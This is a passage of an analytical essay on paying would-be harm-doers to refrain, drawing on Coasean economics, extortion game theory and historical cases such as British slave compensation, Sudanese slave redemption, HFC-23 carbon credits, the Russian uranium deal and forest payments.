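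A confectioner produces sweets, but in 1964 Stanislaw Wellisz suggested that if victims paid, people could threaten to set up harmful businesses purely to collect bribes. G. A. Mumey pressed this objection in 1971, arguing that people would put resources into making threats. Coase himself thought such spending was wasteful. A blackmailer works to uncover a secret and then, if the victim pays, keeps it quiet. In *Blackmail*, Coase (1988) argued that it would be better if the blackmailer had never looked for the secret and had produced something of value instead. The 5 that each impostor spends on looking like a sadist is wasted in the same way.

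*'A magnificent business prospect . . .'* (Medema, 2014) shows that whether economists thought extortion refuted the Coase theorem depended on what they took the theorem to assume. If bargaining is costless and everyone knows everything, a victim and a threatener can settle before the threatener builds a harmful business. The victim ends up poorer, but no resources are wasted. Resources are wasted if the threatener has to build the business before anyone takes the threat seriously. Buying restraint from sadists would be much closer to this second situation.

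According to Medema's *The World(s) in the Model(s)* (2014), David Bramhall and Edwin Mills pointed out in 1966 that paying polluters raises their profits, while charging them for the damage lowers their profits. Either policy can cut each factory's smoke by the same amount, but in the long run higher profits bring new factories into the industry and lower profits drive some out, so total smoke is greater if the victims pay.

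Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, had tentatively made the same objection in 1965 but withdrew it in 1968, reasoning that people would bargain away long-run inefficiency just as they had the short-run kind. Warren Nutter, a former colleague of Coase, defended the theorem differently. In his example, a cattle ranch lies next to a wheat farm. Both can operate side by side only if the land yields enough to cover the damage the cattle do. If it does, the law on who pays for the damage affects only how much of the surplus goes to each plot.

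Neither defence is much help to someone buying out sadists. Calabresi's would require the buyer to reach a bargain with everyone who might ever turn to cruelty. Nutter's works because land next to the wheat is limited, but a threatener can hold his prisoners anywhere, as long as the buyer cares about them.

Scarcity could still limit imitation in some cases. Few people would own a galaxy, so few could imitate a sadist who owns one. But those few could do it easily, since they would only have to claim sadistic motives. A buyer who paid one large owner for restraint might soon receive similar threats from the others.

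Herbert Mohring and J. Hayden Boyd identified the underlying difficulty in 1971. People have to carry on a particular activity to benefit from a right to payment, whereas they would receive a lump sum whatever they did. A payment that nobody could qualify for by taking up cruelty would attract no new sadists, but it is hard to design.

Laboratory experiments have tested the bargaining but not the arrival of newcomers. According to Medema's survey, about 95% of the bargains in experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer were efficient when the participants knew one another's payoffs. In a later experiment, the "victim" faced having to hold a foul-tasting liquid in the mouth for 20 seconds, and 38 of 40 trials still ended efficiently. These results suggest that people can bargain successfully over something unpleasant. However, the experimenters assigned the roles, and nobody else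 could join and make a new threat. Results were mixed when participants had private information about their own payoffs. In some of those experiments bargaining broke down more often, as we would expect if sellers can exaggerate.

### Would buyers stop making offers?

Ord compares these perverse incentives to the way insurance makes people more careless, and accepts that they could erode much of the value of moral trade in some areas. But he argues that people would stop making offers they strongly believed made things worse.

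This argument is good for a single buyer who spends their own money, suffers most of the consequences and can see what they are. Someone who paid their neighbours to give up meat, and then noticed that nearby vegetarians had started eating it, would probably stop paying. The argument is less convincing when other people suffer the consequences. Suppose one buyer gains 80 by paying a sadist, and the news raises the demands on five other buyers by 30 each. The others lose 150 in total, so the group loses 70, but the buyer who paid is still 80 better off.

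Suppose all six are in this position and pay. Each gains 80 from their own purchase and loses 150 because of the other five, which leaves each of them 70 worse off than if nobody had paid. Each might understand this and still pay, because refusing alone would mean giving up the 80 and still losing the 150. To avoid this, they would need an agreement not to pay, which each would be tempted to break.

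Ord grants that a trade can make the world worse by the standards of people who took no part in it, but he expects the good effects on outsiders to outweigh the bad if people of all views trade. The good effects could change the result here, because the other five buyers also gain from the first buyer's purchase if they care about the victims it saved. In the case where only one buyer pays, the purchase is worth making overall if each of the other five values the rescue at more than 14. This is quite possible, since many people would presumably be glad to hear that a torturer had stopped. But whether the purchase is worth making overall depends on how far one payment raises other people's prices, and no general argument can settle that.

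A buyer may also be unable to tell that the offers are making things worse. In the earlier example, the true gain was zero once 40 impostors had joined the ten sadists. But the buyer's records would list 50 sadists, each of whom had taken 20 to refrain from 100 of harm, for a total gain of 4,000. This buyer would be more likely to expand the scheme than to end it, and might conclude that sadism was far more common than anyone had thought.

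Even a buyer who understands the problem may pay when a victim is in danger. Suppose that a buyer who always pays 20 will face ten threats and spend 200. A buyer who never pays will face only one threat, because the other nine people won't bother, but that threat will be carried out and do harm equivalent to 100. The buyer should therefore adopt a no-concessions policy, which is a standing commitment never to pay those who threaten harm. But when the one threatener appears, the buyer could prevent that harm by paying 20. The policy has already deterred the other nine, and following it now means letting someone suffer. Future threats are a reason to refuse, but they are uncertain and distant, while the victim may have a name and a family. A politician who will leave office before the next kidnapping has even less reason to refuse.

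The figure of nine people deterred is made up, and whether refusing to pay deters that many people, or anyone, is an empirical question. The example shows only that a buyer can believe paying makes things worse in the long run and still pay today. Ord's reply does not address this case.

### What threats could do to the future

In most of these examples someone pays, and the result is lost money or some extra harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more concerned about what happens when threats are carried out. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. In an ordinary trade, neither party has reason to wish that the other didn't exist.

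An executed threat is one carried out after a refusal. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if only a small share of the future's resources went into executed threats, much of the future's value could be lost, because harm may count for more than good. Some moral views give suffering extra weight. Creating something terrible might also take far fewer resources than creating something good enough to make up for it. If 99% of resources went to good uses and 1% to executed threats, and each unit spent on threats cancelled out the good from 100 units, the future would be slightly worse than nothing.

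How bad the result is depends on the moral view. Some views put a ceiling on how good the future can be, perhaps because a second galaxy of happy people adds little to the first. On these views, a vast surplus of good above the ceiling can make up for the harm only if we subtract the harm before applying the ceiling, rather than counting good and harm separately.

The table uses an imaginary future with 10,000 units of resources, of which 9,900 go to good uses and 100 to executed threats. Where a view has a ceiling, good can add at most 10 points. Where harm "weighs heavily", each unit cancels 100 units of good. The scores are illustrations, but the last column gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's own conclusions. They call a future mostly great if it achieves most of the value it could have had.

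| Moral view | Score in the example | Would the future be mostly great? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value after subtracting harm; harm doesn't weigh heavily | 10, the maximum | Likely |
| Ceiling on value after subtracting harm; harm weighs heavily | −100 | Unlikely |
| Good and harm counted separately; ceiling on good, equally deep floor on harm | 10 − 10 = 0 | Unlikely, and worth nothing at best |
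| Good and harm counted separately; ceiling on good, no floor on harm | 10 − 100 = −90 | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
| No ceiling; harm doesn't weigh heavily | Up to 9,800 | Uncertain |
| No ceiling; harm weighs heavily | −100 | Unlikely |

On views that put no ceiling on value, a great future would be uncertain even without threats. Each additional galaxy matters as much as the last, so a great future needs most galaxies to be used for what that view considers good. Other people will own many of them and want something else, and trade between such views seldom gains much, as earlier sections explained. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if value-destroying threats were prevented altogether, compromise and trade would fall short only on views of this kind.

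These conclusions assume that executed threats take up a "small but meaningful" fraction of resources, and nobody knows whether they would. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into threats in much depth and that little has been written publicly about them, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely and researchers are reluctant to spread their work. Even so, most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, and they conclude that we should try hard to prevent these even if doing so has downsides. A legal system might do that, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept one or that it would last. People who expect to profit from threats would have little reason to accept it.

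Good actors could also lose most of their resources without anyone carrying out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the right moral view may be less willing to threaten others, in which case extortion would mostly move resources from them to the people who threaten them. Suppose a well-meaning group gives up 5% of its remaining resources each time someone threatens it. After 14 payments, it has less than half of what it started with. Counting atrocities would miss this loss, but the threateners can now spend what they gained as they like.

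A group can avoid executed threats by always paying, but it may lose its resources that way. If it always refuses, it keeps its resources, but some of the threats will be carried out. The worse a group thinks suffering is, the more reason it has to pay, so the more a threatener can expect to get from it. This makes threats of torture most profitable against people who would give up almost anything to prevent it.

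## What happened when people paid for harm to stop

Models can show how payments might attract new harm-doers, but not how often they do. Governments and charities have paid to free slaves, destroy industrial gases, acquire uranium from nuclear weapons and preserve forests. Some of these purchases ended the harm permanently, but in at least one case, part of what the buyers paid for was staged.

### Britain pays its slave owners

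In August 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. It set aside £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to compensate the owners, and nothing for the roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved.

Owners could not easily claim compensation for invented slaves, because most colonies had kept registers since the 1810s. Commissioners processed about 46,000 claims, using the registers to count people and average sale prices from the eight years to 1830 to value them. Owners also could not use the money to buy replacements, because Britain had banned its slave trade in 1807 and, from August 1834, no one in these colonies was legally a slave.

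The purchase was compulsory, so no individual owner could hold out for more. The planters' allies had already bargained in Parliament, where they turned a proposed loan of £15 million into a gift of £20 million. They also won further compensation in labour. The act freed children under six at once but made everyone else an "apprentice", who had to work unpaid for the former owner for most of the week. Parliament meant this to last up to six years, but it ended in 1838 after protests in Britain and the Caribbean.

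Some of the harm moved elsewhere. British people went on eating sugar, and in 1846 Parliament began to lower the duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Slavery lasted until 1886 in Cuba and 1888 in Brazil. The British purchase covered all of the supply under British law but none of the supply outside it, which led to the same kind of leakage that Harstad described for coal.

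We know what Britain paid and that slavery ended, but we know much less about what would have happened without the payment. A large revolt in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32 had convinced many people in London that slavery could not last, and the electoral reform of 1832 had removed some of the planters' allies from Parliament. Parliament might have abolished slavery without compensation a few years later, or the planters' remaining allies might have blocked abolition for a generation. Britain paid £2.50 for each person's year of freedom if the money brought freedom forward by ten years, and £25 if it brought freedom forward by only one.

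### Buying captives in Sudan

During Sudan's civil war, the government armed militias of Baggara, Arab cattle herders, who raided villages of the southern Dinka people and abducted women and children. Dinka families had long paid to get their relatives back, and from 1995 foreign Christian groups helped them. The largest buyer, the Swiss-based charity Christian Solidarity International (CSI), usually paid $50 a person and later $33. By October 1999 it had counted 15,447 people freed, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Africa's New Slave Trade*. By February 2002, when the Irish Times published Declan Walsh's investigation *The great slave scam*, the count was above 64,000. Freeing that many people at those prices would have cost between $2.1 million and $3.2 million.

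Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger's *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption* (2007) treats such purchases as extra demand in an ordinary market. The buyers, who called themselves redeemers, raise the price of a slave. People who want slaves for their labour then buy fewer, but raiders capture more. Which effect is larger depends on how easily raiders can find new victims. The table shows two invented examples from a textbook, the first from Macmillan's *Slave Redemption Works Best When the Supply Curve for Slaves Is Perfectly Inelastic* and the second from Cowen and Tabarrok's *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*. In both, owners hold 1,000 slaves at a price of $15 before the redeemers arrive. The last row divides the redeemers' spending by the fall in the number of people in slavery.

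| | Raiders can't capture more people | Raiders can capture more people |
|---|---|---|
| New price | $50 | $30 |
| People the redeemers buy and free | 800 | 1,600 |
| People newly captured | 0 | 1,200 |
| Fall in the number in slavery | 800 | 400 |
| Cost of each person freed on balance | $50 | $120 |

Suppose a $1 rise in the price leads raiders to capture *s* more people and owners to buy *d* fewer. The share of purchases that new captures cancel out is then

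*s*/(*s* + *d*).

In the second example, a $15 rise adds 1,200 captures and removes 400 sales to owners, so new captives replace three quarters of the people freed. That share can't exceed one, however strongly raiders respond to the higher price. The philosopher Martin Bunzl had feared that freeing one slave might cause more than one other person to be enslaved, until economists persuaded him otherwise. Buying the freedom of ten people would lead raiders to enslave at most ten others, and probably fewer.

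That is reassuring only if we judge the programme by how many people are left in slavery at the end. In the second example, 2,200 people spend some time as slaves, up from 1,000 before. Whether the programme is worthwhile depends on what happens to the extra 1,200 before anyone frees them.

### Why a steady price proves little

Some defenders of the Sudanese programme took the steady price of a slave, around $50, as evidence that the redeemers were not stimulating the trade. *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004) shows why this doesn't follow. In its model, a raider has to find a buyer and then bargain over the price. If a captive's work is worth $100 to an owner, and the raider and owner bargain as equals, they settle on $50. Raiders keep capturing people until the cost of one more capture equals the price, discounted for the time it takes to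 find a buyer.

Redeemers shorten that wait. If a raider has a one in twelve chance of making a sale each month, he waits a year on average. If redeemers raise the chance to one in four, he waits four months. He still gets $50, but sooner, so raiding pays better and more people raid. In this model, as in Karlan and Krueger's, redemption still reduces the number of people who end up as long-term slaves, because captures cost more as raiders make more of them and because raiders sell to redeemers instead of waiting for other buyers.

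The model implies that a charity that refuses to pay more than the going rate may do more harm than one that pays extra. An owner gives up $100 of value by selling a slave who is already at work, so he won't accept $50. A redeemer who offers $50 can therefore buy only from raiders, and frees nobody who was already working for an owner when the programme began. If the redeemer offered slightly more than $100, owners would sell too. Raiders would then face competition and have to wait longer to sell, and raiding could even fall.

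Rogers and Swinnerton nevertheless advise "extreme caution" in Sudan because much of the physical harm happened before a redeemer could pay anyone. Raiders killed men, raped women, stole the cattle and burned the village, and the captives then faced a long march with more beatings. Rogers and Swinnerton contrast this with trafficking by deception, where the victim sets out willingly and the worst harm often begins only on arrival. In that case, buying people from the trafficker might prevent most of the harm even if it attracted more traffickers.

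### Staged rescues

Many of the sellers in Sudan appear to have been posing as slave traders. Walsh describes rebel officials who gathered local villagers, coached the children in stories of abduction, and had a light-skinned soldier or passing trader play the slaver. The southern rebel army, the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), controlled the transport and the interpreters, so visitors had little chance to check. Mario Riva, an Italian missionary who had lived in the area for more than forty years and spoke the language, came across a CSI redemption and recognised some of the supposed slaves as his parishioners. He heard the charity's representative ask whether a man had been a captive. The interpreter instead asked the man whether he had suffered in the war, then translated his "yes" as an account of abduction by Arabs.

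CSI denied being duped, and said that it had its own safeguards and was introducing fingerprinting and video identification. But the SPLA's official spokesman told Walsh that there was a racket "right from the top". Another senior official admitted that the rebels had made enough to buy 27 second-hand Land Cruisers and 10,000 army uniforms by selling Sudanese currency to CSI, which paid with money donated to free slaves.

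It is unclear how many of the 64,000 were genuine. Researchers from the Rift Valley Institute spent eighteen months recording the names of people whom the raiders had taken, and their register lists 11,000, as Fisher-Thompson reports in *Names and Faces of Sudan's Slavery Statistics*. The register is incomplete. The Rift Valley Institute's *The Sudan abduction and slavery project* says that it left out people abducted in government-held areas, with some exceptions, and under-represented the villages along the railway, where fighting kept the researchers away. But it would have to have missed more than 50,000 people for all 64,000 to be genuine. Estimates of the total have varied widely. A State Department report cited in iAbolish's *Slavery Report* put the number of abductions since the war began at anywhere from 14,000 to 200,000. Christian Solidarity International now says that it has rescued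 more than 100,000 people.

Nobody knows whether the payments led to more raids. Human Rights Watch's *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002) opposed foreign purchases partly because of this risk, but found no way to measure the effect, since hardly anyone in the region kept records. UN staff reported unofficially that there were fewer raids in 2000 than in 1999, when CSI's purchases were growing fastest. But the SPLA had begun arming young herders with automatic weapons in 1999, which made raiding more dangerous, so the drop doesn't show that the payments were harmless. The fraud may also have limited the damage, because if much of the money went to officers and actors in the south, little of it would have reached the raiders in the north.

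Raids had effectively ceased by 2002, and deals that offered access to land and markets instead of cash may have helped in some places. According to Human Rights Watch, the Baggara had periodically agreed to stop raiding in return for access to Dinka pastures and rivers in the dry season. CSI describes Arab herders and traders who could use southern markets and grazing land if they helped bring captives home. Grazing rights that last only as long as the peace give a herder no reason to capture more people, but a payment of $50 per captive does.

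### Paid by the tonne

Making HCFC-22, a chemical used in air conditioners and refrigerators, also produces an unwanted gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Factories used to release this gas into the air. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could instead burn it and sell carbon credits, which allowed the buyers to emit more. Factories earned 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 they burned.

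*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that the equipment cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run. One Chinese project expected 10.4 million credits a year. Even at $10 a credit, it would have earned $104 million a year and recovered the cost of the equipment in less than two months, so a factory in that position makes more money if it makes more waste.

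Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found clear evidence of this in Russia, which sold credits under a separate part of the treaty with weaker supervision. They studied all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or a second gas, sulphur hexafluoride. Once the plants could earn credits for the extra gas, waste rose to unprecedented levels without a matching rise in useful output. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes one plant, which made sulphur hexafluoride as a product, where waste rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% after the plant could earn credits. Schneider estimated that 28 to 33 million credits were unearned. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that the four projects received 54 million credits in total, so more than half may have been unearned.

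The plants destroyed the extra gas, so the harm came from buyers abroad, who used the credits instead of cutting their own emissions. The rules originally included safeguards, but Russia removed them for three of the four projects and never applied them to the fourth. Russia could approve its own projects and had an easy emissions target, so it lost nothing by being lenient.

Stricter rules seem to have worked better. Regulators can give a plant too many credits by overestimating what it would have emitted, or too few by underestimating it. If a plant would have emitted 100 tonnes but can earn credits for only 70, the other 30 tonnes of reductions earn no credits and can make up for 30 tonnes of false credits elsewhere. Munnings and colleagues examined twelve projects in China and Mexico and concluded that the two errors probably came close to cancelling out overall. Their conclusion assumes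 that none of these plants would have installed the equipment without the credits, which seems likely because neither government appears to have required it.

The price was still far above the cost. Nineteen projects received 540 million credits, and other countries grew reluctant to pay. When the European Union moved to exclude these credits from its market, Xie Fei, an official at a Chinese climate fund, warned that factories would stop destroying the gas if the trade ended. Climate Control News reported that people saw this as "a global ransom demand". The factories had released the gas for years without threatening anyone, but after they had received large sums for destroying it, the prospect of releasing it again looked like a threat.

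A ban eventually replaced the credits. An amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required producing countries to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable" since 2020, or since they ratified the amendment if that was later. But Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) report in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* that atmospheric measurements imply emissions of 14,200 tonnes in 2023, while known sources and countries' reports account for only 1,600 to 3,700. Measured and expected emissions had agreed closely for the twenty years to 2014. The gap appeared in 2015, just after the factories stopped claiming credits, and grew as some developing countries reported that they were destroying more of the gas.

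The timing fits Xie's warning but doesn't prove it right, because the regional measurements cover less than half of world emissions and an unknown source may exist. Still, eastern China alone emitted about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, when China reported 900 for the whole country. While the credits lasted, factories had to document each tonne they destroyed to get paid. Under the ban they must still destroy the gas, but they have much less reason to prove that they did.

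### Bombs into fuel

After the collapse of the Soviet Union, Russia had huge quantities of bomb-grade uranium and little money to pay the people who guarded it. In 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested that the United States buy the uranium as fuel for power stations. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1993 for 500 tonnes, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013. Russia received about $17 billion.

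The deal is usually said to have eliminated 20,000 warheads, a figure calculated by converting the uranium at 25 kilograms per warhead rather than by counting weapons. Russian plants diluted the material from about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible, to less than 5%. An American company then sold it to electricity companies, and for much of the period it produced about a tenth of American electricity. American monitors could visit the Russian plants and use instruments to check that the uranium had started at weapons grade.

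Russia could have enriched more uranium to sell, but it had no reason to, because the buyer paid roughly the market price of reactor fuel. Making that fuel directly would have taken less work than enriching uranium to 90% and then diluting it to 5%, and could have earned more. In any case, the Soviet Union had stopped producing uranium for weapons in the late 1980s. The Russian chemical plants, however, had an incentive to produce more waste, since a tonne of it cost almost nothing to make and brought in thousands of credits.

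The uranium was also valuable to the buyer. Fuel sales covered most of the price, so the purchase could continue through twenty years of changing governments and several disputes over money. In most of the examples in Harstad's forest model, by contrast, the buyer's value from owning the thing for sale, D, was zero.

As with abolition, we don't know what would have happened without the payment. The uranium might have stayed safely in storage, or someone might have stolen enough for a bomb. Russia also kept hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium and thousands of warheads, and was free to spend the $17 billion on its armed forces. The deal shrank a dangerous surplus but left Russia able to threaten others, and nobody had offered to pay it to give up that ability.

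### Payments for forests

Conservationists have paid for forests both in single deals and year by year. The Bolivian debt swap of 1987, described earlier, was a single deal, and Pelc notes that more than 140 similar swaps have followed. The Bolivian swap was at best a modest success at protecting its forest. Bolivia was slow to pay its share of the roughly $250,000 fund for managing the area, and companies kept logging in the zones around the central reserve. Indigenous people who lived there had little say in the deal, and in 1990 they marched to the capital to demand rights to their land. The creditors had cancelled the debt at the start, so they had nothing left to withhold.

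Brazil set up the Amazon Fund in 2008, mainly with Norwegian money. Donors pay after deforestation has fallen below a baseline, which was at first the 1996–2005 average of 19,500 square kilometres a year. The fund spends the money on projects such as monitoring, fire-fighting and land registration, rather than paying individual farmers for each tree they spare.

Forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell from nearly 28,000 square kilometres in 2004 to about 7,500 in 2009, the year of Norway's first payment, and to about 4,600 in 2012. Most of the fall came before the payments began, and Brazil's own policing of the forest probably deserves much of the credit. The Fund's formula allows $5 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions avoided, so the 2009 result alone justified about $2.2 billion, more than the donors gave in the Fund's first ten years. Brazil could therefore probably have cleared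 a little more forest without losing any payment.

In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that ran the Fund, and the donors stopped paying. Annual clearing reached about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. It fell again after Bolsonaro lost office and his successor revived the Fund in 2023, to below 6,000 by 2025. These changes shouldn't be attributed to the money, because a government's willingness to protect the forest determined both whether it enforced the law and whether it welcomed the Fund.

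Better evidence comes from Guyana's contract with Norway. Anand Roopsind and colleagues (2019) compared Guyana with similar countries that had no such contract, and estimated that it lost 35% less tree cover during the payments of 2010–2015 than it otherwise would have. When the payments stopped, the losses rose. In Uganda, Seema Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) offered payments to forest owners in randomly chosen villages. Over two years those villages lost 4.2% of their tree cover, compared with 9.1% in the villages without payments. This is the only evaluation here that assigned offers at random, so it gives the clearest evidence of what would have happened without them.

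The results were much worse where sellers helped set the default. Thales West and colleagues (2023) examined forest projects that sold carbon credits based on their own forecasts of how much forest would otherwise be cleared. They compared these forecasts with what happened in similar forests nearby and concluded that only about 6% of the expected credits represented real reductions in emissions.

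### Comparing the purchases

The table compares the cases on four features that might explain the results. "Default" covers both what the seller had at the start and what would have happened without payment.

| Purchase | Was the stock fixed? | Was new supply banned? | Could anyone check the default? | One sale or many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaves in British colonies | Yes, and registers listed it | Yes, by law with real enforcement | The number of people, but not when they would otherwise have gone free | One |
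| Captives in Sudan | No, raiders could take more | Yes, by treaties and Sudan's own laws, but the government didn't enforce them | No | Many |
| HFC-23 | No, factories could make more | Not during the payments | Partly, where regulators set strict baselines | Many |
| Russian uranium | Yes, in practice | No, but Russia had stopped production | The quantity and enrichment, but not the risk of theft | One contract with deliveries over 20 years |
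| Bolivian forest | Yes | Bolivia promised to restrict logging | No | One |
| Amazon forest | Yes, but clearing could speed up | Partly, depending on the government | Satellites could measure clearing, but not what it would otherwise have been | Many |

The most important factor seems to be whether sellers can profitably add to the stock being bought. They couldn't in British abolition or the uranium deal, the two cases where buyers clearly removed what they paid for. The factories and raiders could, and in Sudan faking captives was even easier than taking them.

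Repetition by itself seems to matter less. American buyers took deliveries of uranium for twenty years without encouraging anyone to make more. Repeated payments were dangerous in Russia's chemical plants because each one rewarded new waste. They can even help by giving the buyer leverage. Norway could stop paying Brazil when the forest lost its protection, while Bolivia's creditors had no such leverage. But the harm may resume when yearly payments stop, as it did in Guyana and perhaps in the HFC-23 factories.

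A ban on new supply worked in the British colonies, where the state that passed the law could also enforce it. In Sudan, according to Human Rights Watch, the government failed to enforce its own laws against kidnapping and forced labour, and the HFC-23 ban may have the same problem. Only the buyer in the Ugandan experiment had a reliable way to find out what would have happened without the payments. The other buyers did well when they could count what they were buying and nobody could produce more.

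Six purchases are too few to separate the effects of these features, and the purchases also differed in other ways. Britain and the United States were powerful governments that dealt with identifiable sellers, whereas CSI was a charity in a war zone that relied on an army for transport. A better-organised buyer might have avoided the fraud even though the stock wasn't fixed.

For a buyer who faces a destructive principal, territory is more like the uranium, because nobody can make another galaxy to sell. Victims are more like the captives, because an owner with advanced AI might create or capture new ones with little effort. A fee for each victim spared would then have the same weakness as a fee for each tonne of gas destroyed. Buying the territory avoids that weakness, but it doesn't stop other owners from claiming that they too have cruel plans.

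### Sellers who wanted money

The comparison has a large limit because nearly all of these sellers wanted money, and the harm was only a means of getting it or a side effect. Planters wanted cheap labour for their sugar, factory owners wanted to sell refrigerant, and Russia wanted hard currency, so cash could replace what they gave up. When British planters lost their slaves, many recruited indentured workers from India, often on harsh terms, and went on growing sugar. A sadist who sells his victims can't get what he wanted from them by hiring workers or installing better equipment, and if he takes cash, he will use it to find more victims.

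Sudan comes closest to the harder case. The anthropologist Jok Madut Jok, whom Rogers and Swinnerton quote, thought slavery there was "less an economic practice than a cultural project". Many owners were poor, lived little better than their captives, and believed they were doing them a favour by bringing them into a superior culture. Such an owner might refuse to sell at the going rate, or at any price. The government in Khartoum used the raids as a cheap weapon against the rebels, and according to Human Rights Watch it often threatened the Baggara when they tried to make peace with the Dinka. CSI could pay the people who held the captives, but it had nothing to offer the government that armed the raiders and wanted the raids to continue.

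## What refusing to pay achieves

Unlike the redeemers in Sudan, governments that face kidnappers often announce a no-concessions policy. If everyone believes the policy, people who threaten harm only for money have no reason to try, so the government never has to act on it. If some people don't believe it, or want the harm more than the money, the government still saves the ransom, but the victims suffer.

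### Alice's button

In Baumann's example from an earlier section, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice threatens to spend $500 on destroying all of Bob's money unless he sends her $1,000. Once Bob has refused, carrying out the threat would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so he can ignore it if he expects her to act in her own interest at that point. Alice therefore needs to commit herself to carrying out the threat, perhaps by staking her reputation on it, and Bob has reason to commit himself to refusing before she commits.

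In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann suggests that extortion works well only if three ratios all favour the threatener.

| Condition | Alice's original threat | A change that would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener stands to gain more than she risks (*r*₁ above 1) | 1,000 / 500 = 2 | Pressing costs Alice $5,000, so *r*₁ = 0.2 |
| Giving in costs the victim less than the extra loss if the threat goes ahead (*r*₂ below 1) | 1,000 / 9,000 = 0.11 | Alice demands $9,000, so *r*₂ = 9 |
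| The threat hurts the victim more than the threatener (*t* above 1) | 10,000 / 500 = 20 | Pressing destroys all of Alice's money too, so *t* = 1 |

The first two ratios are easier to interpret as odds. If Alice binds herself to the threat, she gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making if she thinks the chance that he'll pay is above one in three. In general, the chance has to exceed 1/(1 + *r*₁). Bob loses $1,000 by paying. If he refuses, his expected loss is $10,000 times the chance that she presses, so he should pay if he thinks that chance is above 10%.

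Bob's policy therefore only has to convince Alice that the chance he'll pay is below a third. If pressing cost her $5,000, even an 80% chance of payment would not tempt her.

Baumann offers the conditions as rules of thumb. The third adds little when the ransom is money that both sides value equally, because if the demand is larger than Alice's cost and smaller than half of Bob's possible loss, the threat must hurt him more than twice as much as her. The button that ruins them both already fails the first condition, because Alice would be risking $10,000 to gain $1,000.

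### Bob's button

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. That cuts *r*₁ from 2 to 0.4 and *t* from 20 to 4.4. Alice would now need to be more than 71% sure that Bob will pay.

Counterthreats have the same weakness as threats. After Alice presses her button, Bob has nothing left, and retaliating would put him $1,000 in debt and recover nothing. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. That seems right, since many people will take revenge at a loss. But preparing to retaliate can look just like preparing to attack, and it can make a conflict worse for both sides.

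Most people leave retaliation to the state, which makes extortion a crime. No police force had authority over the superpowers in the Cold War, but each could destroy the other, so neither could sensibly demand money in return for not dropping a bomb. Baumann proposes that potential victims form alliances to deter threateners in a similar way. Each member would be tempted to let the others do the work, because everyone benefits from fewer threats whether or not they helped reduce them.

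Bob could also hold his wealth in a form that Alice can't use. If he had a PhD instead of money, she could threaten to erase it with her button, but he would have nothing for her to demand. Or he could hide what he cares about, so that she doesn't know what to threaten. Neither option helps the buyers considered here much, because they own resources that anyone could use, and a buyer who has campaigned publicly against cruelty has already revealed what they care about.

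### Who commits first

Alice and Bob would not necessarily avoid this contest even if they could predict each other perfectly. Suppose both are AI systems that can read each other's code. If Bob's code makes him refuse every threat, Alice sees that she has nothing to gain and leaves him alone. But if Alice's code makes her press the button whenever someone refuses, Bob sees this and pays. Perfect prediction is consistent with either outcome, because it lets each of them see what the other has committed to but doesn't determine which of them gets to commit first.

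If only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may have the advantage. Suppose Bob can read Alice's code but she can't read his. If she commits to carrying out her threat unless he pays, he can see that the commitment is real, so he pays. But she can't see whether he has committed to refusing, so she may threaten him anyway. Baumann reports this argument but thinks it is unclear whether better prediction generally helps threateners or their victims.

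Bob can strengthen his position by announcing publicly that he never gives in, so that he would lose his credibility as well as the $1,000 if he paid. He might also refuse to consider any evidence that a threat is real. Some decision theorists similarly recommend acting on whatever policy would have looked best before the evidence arrived. But Alice can do the same, and ignore any evidence that Bob won't pay. If both commit to this without seeing what the other has done, she presses the button, and they end up with $9,500 and nothing.

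Bob has a further reason to refuse, which is that paying Alice could attract other threateners. If nine more people came with the same demand, paying all ten would cost him $10,000, as much as Alice can destroy. Refusing her would then leave him no worse off than paying, even if he were certain that she would press.

### If Alice enjoys it

So far, pressing the button has left Alice worse off. Suppose instead that she hates Bob, and seeing him ruined is worth $1,500 to her. After the $500 cost, pressing leaves her $1,000 better off by her own standards. She doesn't need to commit herself in advance to pressing it, because she will want to press it if Bob refuses. Baumann's first ratio no longer makes sense, since it divides what Alice could gain by what she would lose, and she would lose nothing. If Bob is known never to pay, she has no reason to make a demand before pressing the button.

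Bob's own button would still deter her, because it would cost her $2,000, more than pressing hers is worth to her. Punishment can therefore deter a sadist who has something to lose, even though refusing to pay cannot.

The table sets the two kinds of seller against the buyer's two choices.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere harm-doer | The harm stops if the seller keeps the deal. The buyer bears the cost. | The harm goes ahead, as it would have done anyway. The victims bear the cost. |
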